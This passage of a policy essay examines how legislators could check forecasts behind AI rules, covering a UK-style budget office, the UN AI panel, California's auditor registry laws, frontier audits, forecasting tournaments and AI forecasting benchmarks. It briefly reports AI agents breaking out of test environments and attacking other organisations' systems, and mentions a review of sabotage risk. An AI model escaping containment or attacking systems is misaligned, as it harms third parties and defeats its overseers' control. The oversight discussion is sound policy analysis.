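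Under its charter, the UK government intends to use the forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) as the official ones, but it may reject them if it explains why to Parliament. The OBR's economists have a legal right to government information that they reasonably need. They may not comment on alternative policies, which keeps them out of arguments about what the government ought to do. The Chancellor appoints the head of the OBR, but only with the consent of a parliamentary committee.

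The 2011 Act also requires the OBR to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. Its economists compare their predictions with what happened and try to separate errors caused by later policy changes from their own. These reviews have not always stopped errors from recurring. For much of the 2010s, the OBR kept predicting a recovery in productivity that didn't come. But anyone could see the pattern in the OBR's own publications and discount the next forecast accordingly.

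On 23 September 2022 the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The OBR had given him a draft on his first day and offered to update it, but he didn't accept the offer. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and within five days the Bank of England had to intervene by buying government bonds. By mid-October Kwarteng had lost his job and his successor had reversed most of the cuts. Investors disliked the cuts themselves, and pension funds that had to sell bonds in a hurry made the fall in bond prices worse, so nobody can say how much of the damage came from the missing forecast. But it probably added to the damage, because investors had no independent figures for judging the plan.

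Parliament responded with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. Before a government announces measures worth more than about 1 percent of national income, it must ask the OBR for an assessment. If it doesn't, the OBR must publish one anyway. Emergency measures meant to be temporary are exempt.

A small office could do the same for AI. It would publish probabilities for a fixed list of questions about capabilities and harms, and report its errors each year. Legislators who proposed a burdensome rule would have to use its forecasts or explain why they hadn't. The office would also estimate how much of the risk the rule would remove, as the OBR examines how much a tax will raise. No panel or institute now makes this estimate for AI laws, and the premise it addresses is the one with the least evidence. Newsom could have asked such an office for his trajectory analysis, and Wiener could have asked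 it to check the veto message.

The OBR gets better feedback on its forecasts than an AI office would. It learns within about a year how much the government borrowed, and statisticians agree on how to count it. An AI office would get similar feedback on capability forecasts, though it would have to keep replacing its questions as models became too capable for the existing tests. It would get almost no feedback on forecasts of catastrophes. Its published record might then mislead people into treating its accuracy about test scores as proof that it was also right about pandemics.

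The OBR examines a government, which can order its own departments to hand over their data, while an AI office would need data from private companies, some of them abroad. A government that ignores the OBR may also face higher borrowing costs within days, because its lenders read the forecasts. A legislature that passed an AI law without a forecast would not face that pressure from lenders.

### Speed, politics and expertise

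Critics of public panels often point to the IPCC, whose full cycle takes five to seven years. A forecast about frontier AI would be largely out of date by then. The UN panel has answered this criticism fairly well. Ressa said its members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half. In September 2026, the 40-member panel published its first thematic brief, on an incident that OpenAI had disclosed only two months earlier. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The brief, described in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, treats the incident as a documented case of AI systems pursuing a goal that their developers hadn't given them.

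Working quickly, however, makes errors more likely. The panel's main text gives 1.2 percent a year as the survey's median for what AI will add to American productivity growth. Its footnote gives the same figure for total productivity growth, which would include some growth even without AI. The mistake is small, but it concerns one of the few numerical forecasts the panel singles out, and a slower process with outside reviewers would probably have caught it. The brief on Hugging Face explains an incident that had already happened, which is easier to do quickly than predicting one.

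Political pressure is a harder problem, because governments created the panel and can end it. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference at a review in the session that begins in September 2027, before the members' terms expire. Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee, saying he had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The American delegate complained that the selection had not been transparent and said, as the Inquirer reported, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. The objection about ceding authority fits the panel poorly, since it has no authority over anyone, but it shows that the panel's findings may carry little weight in the United States, where they matter most.

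Bengio replies that the panel protects itself by making no recommendations. He said at the launch that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences. He added that people who had watched governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries had advised the UN to keep the two apart. This separation makes it easier for a government to accept a finding without accepting a policy. But the panel hasn't always kept to it. Its report states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems, which is a recommendation. Both co-chairs also argue for policies outside the panel, as Bengio acknowledged. Scientists are entitled to do that, but someone who distrusts their politics won't be reassured that they do it in a separate role.

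When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. That would let outsiders check whether a finding stayed in a report because of the evidence or because of bargaining.

The last common objection is that public bodies don't know enough. Companies pay far more than governments for the same specialists. The General Assembly also asked for expertise in AI and related fields, which is not the same as a record of accurate forecasting. Morse and colleagues would draw on industry knowledge through an advisory council and allow up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, but keep them off the committee that writes the final report. The UN panel can consult outside experts informally. After its September brief, Guterres encouraged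 specialists from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

Advice of this sort can correct technical mistakes, but the panel still depends on what its advisers choose to reveal. The panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers decide to share. At the launch, Ressa asked that independent evaluators and official statisticians get access to data on how AI systems behave in use, with safeguards for users' privacy. Until they have it, even an excellent panel will judge companies' forecasts largely on evidence the companies selected.

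## Licensed private verifiers as checkers

AI companies might show a private verifier evidence that they would withhold from a government panel. Companies in other industries already open confidential records to accountants, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. A verifier of AI companies would similarly inspect what a company doesn't publish and tell outsiders whether they can believe its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for such verifiers, and California has begun to regulate them.

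Brundage and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't grade its own work, a practice with a mixed record in other industries. Publishing more doesn't solve the problem, because some details of a model's safeguards should stay confidential and most readers couldn't interpret the rest. They also don't want to rely entirely on governments, which may lack the staff, expertise and speed. Outsiders get inside access today, but usually under private contracts that let the developer influence when they test, what they look at and what they publish.

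The 48 contributors include Bengio, Bommasani, Casper and Trager, who also worked on several of the assessments and proposals already discussed, so their support for outside scrutiny isn't independent of that work. Others work for organizations that could gain from a growing market for audits, such as the AI Underwriting Company and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

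### Controls, capabilities and forecasts

Suppose a company promises stronger protections once a model scores 60 percent on a test of how well it plans laboratory work. An auditor examining the company's controls checks whether staff ran the test on time, recorded the result honestly and added the protections once the score reached 60 percent. If she is examining the model's current capability, she runs the test herself, perhaps with better prompts, to see whether the score is right.

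To check the forecast, she has to ask why the company chose 60 percent. She needs to know whether a model that scores lower gives a malicious novice little help, and how soon the next model will reach 60 percent.

### How a frontier AI audit would work

Brundage and colleagues propose an audit that covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor verifies the company's claims and compares its practice with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

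She examines the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware, and how its managers make decisions about safety. A model that passes every test can still do harm if thieves can easily copy it, or if employees use it internally without proper oversight.

The audit report must state how much confidence the audit deserves, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company and mainly supports conclusions about particular systems. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At that level, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4. Nobody can yet carry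 out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, so every audit still depends partly on the company's honesty.

The auditor's access depends on the level. It may include a model's internal workings, the training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of her team might read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system might summarise them. She would have to test the AI summaries too, because she would be relying on one model to learn about another.

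The verifier chooses her own measures, and the company may correct factual errors but not influence her conclusions. The board and executives receive the full report, and regulators sometimes do too, while the public may get a summary or a redacted version. Because a model update can make an accurate finding misleading within days, each finding states the conditions it depends on and expires when they no longer hold. Between full audits, there is automated monitoring, with fresh reviews after major releases or incidents.

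Most of this work concerns controls and present capability. The conditions attached to findings come closer to checking a forecast. If an auditor writes that a finding holds until the company trains a model with four times as much computation, she predicts that smaller increases won't matter, and others can later see whether she was right. She could also examine a company's public prediction about its next models, since that is a claim about safety. But an audit of this kind doesn't cover a legislature's forecast of how much harm AI will do, or how much of it a law will prevent, because that isn't a company's claim.

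### California's auditor registry

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, make California the first American state to regulate who may audit AI. From 1 January 2029, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an AI system needs to comply with state law.

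This is a compliance audit. The auditor must report whether the company followed those of its own safety standards that fall within the audit's scope, but she doesn't have to say whether the standards are any good. In the example above, she would confirm that the company acted when its model scored 60 percent, but she wouldn't have to judge whether 60 percent was the right threshold.

The rules on independence are fairly strict. An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair her judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count. She may not audit her own work. Anyone who held a responsible job in the area under audit must wait 12 months after leaving the company before auditing it. An auditor also may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, but she may take one as soon as she finishes, which gives an auditor who hopes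 to join the company an obvious reason to be lenient. An earlier draft would have made her wait a year, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period in both directions.

Licensed accountants don't have to follow these rules if they comply with their own profession's, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The agency can remove any other auditor from the register, after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

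An auditor must disclose the limits of her work, including any important evidence or systems she couldn't see. But she gives the report to the company she audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. An unpublished report offers little to someone who believes the state must justify its rules with evidence the public can check. Auditors do have to keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years, so a court might see them later.

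### Independent verification organizations

The companion law, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), creates a higher tier of auditor that developers may choose to hire. The agency may designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing how to measure them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

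Assessing risk is broader than auditing controls, and an IVO need not do compliance audits to qualify. But under the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency judges applicants by their skill with AI systems "in operation". A model that a company plans to train next year isn't in operation, so an IVO could qualify without showing any skill at forecasting.

Earlier drafts came closer to having private verifiers check the forecasts. In one, private bodies would have certified AI models and reported every year on whether safeguards were adequate for "observed and potential risks". Another, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, would have let a covered audit measure a system against an "advanced safety standard". A third had auditors assess whether the model itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability. Legislators removed all of these provisions.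 An IVO's annual report now covers its methods, its funding and changes to its governance, but not how often it has been right.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organization Fathom as the source of the bill. One contributor to *Frontier AI Auditing* works at Fathom, so the paper and the bill share some support.

### What an audit is worth in court

Legislators also changed how much an audit would protect a company in court. In the first version of the certification plan, a company sued over injury or property damage could have offered its model's certificate as an affirmative defence, meaning a reason to escape liability even if the other side proved its claims. A later draft weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise.

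Under the final text, the fact that an auditor performed an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law firm on Mondaq thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but admits that the phrase is unclear. The phrase does not cover the audit's result, so a company might try to use even a critical audit to show that it was careful. The injured person's lawyer would presumably ask to see the report.

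A liability shield could lead companies to buy lenient audits and use them against the people they harm. The enacted clause largely addresses this concern, because a court can still find that an audited company was careless. But a weaker shield also gives companies less reason to volunteer. Suppose a company faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing a $1 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $10 million. A complete defence could be worth up to $10 million a year, so the company would readily pay $3 million for an audit. If evidence of the audit lowers its chance of losing by only a tenth, the saving is $1 million, and the company needs some other reason to pay $3 million. California's legislature was probably right to prefer the weaker clause, since a covered audit doesn't show that the company's thresholds were sound. However, careful companies are the most likely to use the resulting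 voluntary scheme.

### The order and the November recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) explains that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems, and the public was alarmed. Newsom now sought advice on measures that included an emergency shutdown requirement, which he had rejected when he vetoed SB 1047. The attacks seem to have influenced this change more than the trajectory analysis he had requested in 2024.

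The order brings the dates forward. The agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and finish its main work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Registration still does not become compulsory for auditors until 2029.

Newsom also asked state agencies and outside experts to consider placing IVOs inside frontier companies to audit them regularly, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Another proposal was to have outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file under state law, using standards that an IVO considers adequate. This verification could extend to forecasts, because a company's risk assessment has to rest on some view of what its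 models might do. Much would depend on whether the standard has verifiers question the company's method, which would begin to check the forecast, or only confirm that the company followed it, which would check another control.

The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later. His four outside advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous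 AI models*.

Compulsory tests with proper access would be a large improvement on the September laws, and would move verifiers from checking controls to checking present capability. The tests would also make the state responsible for the forecasts. If officials choose a test that misses the real danger, every verifier will apply it and every company may pass. Verifiers would probably notice such a mistake before anyone else, so the state should ask them every year whether its standards still measure the right things.

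Two of the recommended powers depend heavily on forecasts. Officials could order a company to halt a model immediately, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of it. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to obey in the meantime. If officials halt a model and nothing happens, nobody will know whether the order prevented a disaster. The state's emergency office would have to investigate each order afterwards, and it could still examine the evidence and reasoning behind it.

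The state would also gain power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The case for that power depends on forecasts that companies will achieve this, that the results will be dangerous and that a cap in one state will help. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports a related recommendation that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. An IVO could verify those figures, which would give independent forecasters much better data. The recommendations CalMatters lists don't include a check on the forecasts themselves.

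None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He mentioned incident reporting and shutdown authority. Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation but did not endorse the whole plan.

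### Mandatory audits, voluntary pledges and risk reports

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than California's September laws in one respect. It requires annual audits from 2028, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor. Annual audits make it harder for controls to lapse unnoticed, but they test a forecast only if the auditor must also assess whether the company is preparing for the right dangers.

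The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. An auditor could confirm that a board committee meets regularly without learning whether its members' expectations about AI are realistic.

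Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access, could learn more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies give such people "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models*. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges are voluntary, but a law based on Newsom's order could require a similar arrangement.

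An embedded evaluator can see what a company expects before the results come in, while an auditor who arrives once a year finds only the predictions that someone chose to keep. Before a training run, the evaluator could ask the company's researchers to predict the new model's scores on a list of tests. She would store the predictions securely and compare them with the actual scores afterwards. After several models, she would know whether the company tends to underestimate its progress.

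Some outside reviewers already examine companies' arguments about risk. In 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on whether one of Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work. METR broadly agreed that the risk was very low but questioned parts of the reasoning. This was closer to checking a harm forecast than a covered AI audit would be, because METR examined the argument itself. But Anthropic had agreed to the review, and the report covered only one of its models, which gives little evidence about how dangerous other companies' models will be in 2028.

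### Standards, staff and overlapping rules

Business groups doubted that AI auditing was ready for a registry. According to a Citizen Portal summary of a hearing on AB 1405, a representative of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature", saying there were no objective standards for judging auditors. She warned that auditors of uneven quality would create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, supported the bill at the same hearing, saying that business couldn't work without audited accounts and that the bill was a good first step.

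The Chamber had a point, since the enacted law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that they may not be. An accountant can check last year's sales against invoices and bank records using settled rules, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, and their experience may help others write better standards. The objection is stronger against a scheme that lets companies advertise an audit as proof of safety, and both California laws require the agency to state publicly that it isn't endorsing an auditor or an AI system.

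There may also be too few qualified people. An auditor of a frontier company needs to understand AI models, computer security and corporate governance, and AI companies want to hire the same specialists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing firms form consortia, and they want an accreditation programme with certificates for different specialities. They acknowledge that the field could grow so fast that audits become a formality. A legislature that requires audits before enough people can do them well will mostly get bad ones. The shortage is easier to manage if the requirement applies first to the few most advanced companies, for which Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2.

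The shortage of qualified auditors also makes independence harder. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. That would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, though with only a handful of qualified firms, it might soon be assigned the same one again. A later section discusses experiments on who should pay auditors.

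Overlapping rules are another problem. A company usually offers much the same model in every state, so it could face separate audits in Illinois, in California and under federal commitments. SB 813 directs the agency to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable, and to align its criteria with existing standards. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Brundage and colleagues would add a national "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with power to revoke accreditation.

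These measures would reduce duplicate paperwork, but identical methods aren't always desirable. Verifiers who forecast separately can expose each other's mistakes, and governments lose that advantage when they all rely on one panel. Verifiers could follow common rules for access, independence and reporting while using different forecasting methods, provided that the company couldn't pick the verifier with the most reassuring view.

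### Extending audits to forecasts

Accountants can examine a forecast without promising that it will come true. Under American attestation standards, an accountant can examine a company's financial forecast and give an opinion on whether its assumptions are well supported and provide a reasonable basis for it, while warning readers that the actual results will probably differ. AB 1405 already refers to the accounting profession's attestation standards, so this approach wouldn't be entirely new to the law.

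California could extend a covered audit in the same way. A developer would list the assumptions behind its risk assessment and its safety thresholds, much as Barnett and Thiergart recommend, and the auditor would say which ones the evidence supports. To check the 60 percent threshold, she would look for laboratory studies comparing novices who used a model with novices who didn't, and ask whether the model had already improved faster than the company expected. Her team would need biologists and forecasters as well as software engineers.

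The agency could also ask for a record of accuracy. AB 1405 requires an auditor to explain the basis for any claim about how reliable her methods are. For an auditor who judges forecasts, the natural basis is a set of dated probabilities, with scores for those that have resolved. An IVO could include these in its annual report to the legislature. It could keep a forecast confidential as long as publishing it would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, and publish it afterward.

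Audits of companies still wouldn't show what a law achieves. To find out, the legislature would have to hire a verifier to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the law. Voluntary audits make this comparison difficult because careful companies may be more likely to volunteer, so audited companies might have fewer incidents even if the audits didn't help. If the state required audits of some companies a year before others, the comparison would be fairer, but only for incidents that happen often enough to compare.

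A good record could lead people to trust an IVO too much, as it could with a public forecasting office. Credit rating agencies are private forecasters whose ratings express how likely borrowers are to repay. Those registered with American regulators must publish statistics on their past ratings' performance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave their highest rating to many mortgage securities that later failed. Their respectable record on corporate bonds was poor evidence of skill with a newer and more complicated product. They were also paid by the issuers, who wanted high ratings.

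## Tournaments, markets and model forecasts as checks

Professors, civil servants and licensed auditors can all be bad at forecasting. Some people therefore want legislators to trust whoever has the best record of scored forecasts, whatever their position or credentials. Their evidence comes mostly from forecasting tournaments, in which amateurs have sometimes beaten specialists. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) reports that crowds of keen amateurs predicted near-term trends in the COVID-19 pandemic better than public health professionals did.

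Judging forecasters by their records suits frontier AI in some ways, because experts disagree and many of those who know most work for the companies. A citizen who can't judge a scientist's argument can still check the scientist's record by comparing dated forecasts with outcomes. But the record doesn't show whether skill at one kind of question carries over to another, which was the problem with the credit rating agencies.

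### Tournaments, panels and markets

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write questions with a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Entrants submit probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and later receive a score. The public site GJ Open ranks entrants by their accuracy relative to the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments.

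Prizes can distort forecasts. If only the winner is paid, someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely may have a better chance of winning if she says 99 percent, because a bold forecast that turns out to be right beats a cautious one. She also has a reason to keep useful information to herself. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proposes scoring rules that reward sharing, though it also describes the existing communities on GJ Open and Metaculus as healthy and collaborative.

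Someone then has to combine the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Samotsvety, a small team of successful forecasters, discards the extremes and takes the geometric mean of the remaining odds. If three people give 1, 10 and 50 percent, the average is about 20 percent, the median is 10 percent, and the geometric mean of all three odds corresponds to about 9 percent. A legislature that planned to act at 15 percent would act if it used the average but not if it used either of the others. It would have to choose the formula before seeing the forecasts, because otherwise it could pick the one that gave the answer it wanted.

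A standing panel answers questions repeatedly, so outsiders can track how opinion changes. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute. It has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, a small sum by the standards of AI policy (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*).

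The panel answers questions in waves, each on one subject. For the second wave, on AI in science and medicine, the institute collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Panellists also explain their forecasts, and the institute reports each group separately, so readers can see whether the experts disagree with the superforecasters, who have track records in forecasting. In the eighth wave, panellists answered one of the first wave's questions again (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)).

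*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. A legislator who relied on the panel would therefore write rather different rules from one who believed the companies.

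A panel's forecast is easy to misread, as an early mistake by the Forecasting Research Institute shows. The institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. It then published the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 25 percent for rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

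In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract costs 30 cents and a trader thinks the event has a 40 percent chance, she expects to make 10 cents on each one she buys. Her buying pushes up the price. When nobody sees a bargain any longer, observers can read the price as a probability. Traders with good information can profit from it without having to persuade a committee.

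Prediction markets work badly when few people trade. Suppose $5,000 is enough to halve the price of a contract on an AI accident, and a high price would lead a regulator to impose a pause costing some company $100 million. The company would be willing to lose the $5,000 to keep the price down. In a busy market, other traders would take its money and push the price back up. But contracts on distant events seldom attract that much interest because buyers have to tie up their money for years, and nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone.

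### Predicting the other forecasters

Tournaments and markets can't score a forecast about 2060 in time to be useful. They also can't score a claim about what a law would have changed, because only one future will happen, either with the law or without it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues devised reciprocal scoring for such questions. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

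Rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers need not encourage conformity, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain with an example. Three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They might all say zero, all copy 100 million from a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if one of them, Anna, always does the modelling, and the others know that someone like her is taking part, they can match her only by doing it too.

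The argument also assumes that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone who works hard expects other hard workers to reach the same answer. The second assumption is doubtful for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of 100 or more after months of discussion. In such a group, a forecaster who wants the prize should report what the typical member believes, even if she has good reasons to think that belief is wrong.

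She should also ignore anything the other team can't find out. Karger, Monrad and colleagues reply that large teams solve this. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5 percent (0.9^50). That answer works for an obscure article, but not for an alarming test result that a company has kept secret. Everyone on the other team will miss the result, so an insider who took it into account would lose money.

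In the first of two experiments, 1,284 people recruited online predicted ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date less than four weeks away. Some could win prizes for accuracy and others for matching a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, the two groups did about equally well, and both beat a control group whose prizes depended on luck. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

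This is weaker support than it seems. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the experiment was closer to another method, in which a proficient forecaster's answer stands in for the outcome. The superforecasters whom people were trying to match could themselves win prizes for being right about the outcome, whereas with a forecast about 2060, everyone's pay would depend only on other people's answers.

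The second experiment had no such anchor. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, while the country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and more than 316,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Separate teams can agree closely and still share a large error. Seven of the 19 participants who answered a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they estimated the average difference at only 15 percent.

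In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend the method for risks to humanity's survival, but they allow that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. Their assessment seems about right. The method is a reasonable way to make people think hard about a question that has no answer yet, but their agreement is not a substitute for knowing the answer.

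### Forecasts from inside the companies

All these forecasters work from public information. The economist Jason Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI models make the forecasts using the same information the companies have. He wants forecasts of harm to trigger rules. He thinks rules triggered by a capability, such as if-then commitments, may act too late, because a model could become dangerous in a way nobody had measured.

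A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models, which Abaluck calls evaluators, on top of different frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. A dashboard would show how the probabilities changed. If they rose too high, the company would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an extensive audit. It could resume once the forecast probability of disaster after resumption had fallen for a fixed period.

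This last condition is an attractive part of the plan because a company would know which number it had to bring down to end the pause, and could do so by improving its safeguards. People who call for a pause often don't say what would end it, and a company has little reason to cooperate with a pause that might last forever.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. His biological example has five parts.

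| Part of the forecast | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | Before 1 June 2028, OpenAI makes GPT-7 generally available to software developers without stronger biological safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, checking who is asking and restricting access |
| The outcome and its severity | AI assistance contributes to a biological incident that kills at least a million people |
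| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place and population | Human deaths anywhere in the world |
| The model's role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access was a substantial cause |

Leaving out any part would let people argue about the answer afterwards. Even so, the example still has two problems. First, the forecast would cover about 17 months of use if OpenAI released the model in January 2028, but only 12 if it did so at the end of May. Second, investigators would have to decide whether GPT-7 was a substantial cause, perhaps from a dead terrorist's notes, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that he could have found everything in a library.

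Because almost every forecast of this kind will resolve as "no", Abaluck wants the evaluators to forecast more frequent events as well. These include the release dates of new models, their scores on future tests, security incidents short of disaster, and how much a new model can speed up training an older one. He would compare the results with those of superforecasters and prediction markets before anyone relied on the system. An evaluator that did badly on these questions should not be trusted on the rare ones, though doing well would be much weaker evidence that it can forecast rare events.

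### How well AI models forecast

Abaluck's evidence that models can forecast at all comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test that Karger, Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper of the same name. Every two weeks they release 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have learned the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest come from databases, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by a tenth. For the database questions, forecasters give probabilities for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

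In 2024, superforecasters, members of the public and 17 language models answered a shared set of 200 questions. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.096 and the public's about 0.121, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026). The best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did roughly as well as the public. Abaluck extended the comparison to 2025 and 2026 and found that models had improved, but he still put the best of them near the public median and below the superforecasters. He therefore proposed that superforecasters supplement the evaluators until the models caught up.

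Newer results have overtaken his. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (summer 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute judged that the gap had probably closed. It cautioned that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and that this estimate gets less reliable every year. It also noted that the margins of error overlap considerably. Lightning Rod, which enters its own models, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the median superforecaster still led the table in July, with several models close behind. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, which should settle more than further extrapolation would.

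*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, is less favourable to the models. It reports that a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the difference in one contest could have been due to chance. In May 2026 the humans were still ahead of every individual system. Metaculus staff write their questions by hand, whereas ForecastBench generates half of its questions automatically from databases, and these may suit models better. Metaculus expected the gap it measured to close around June 2027 if the trend continued.

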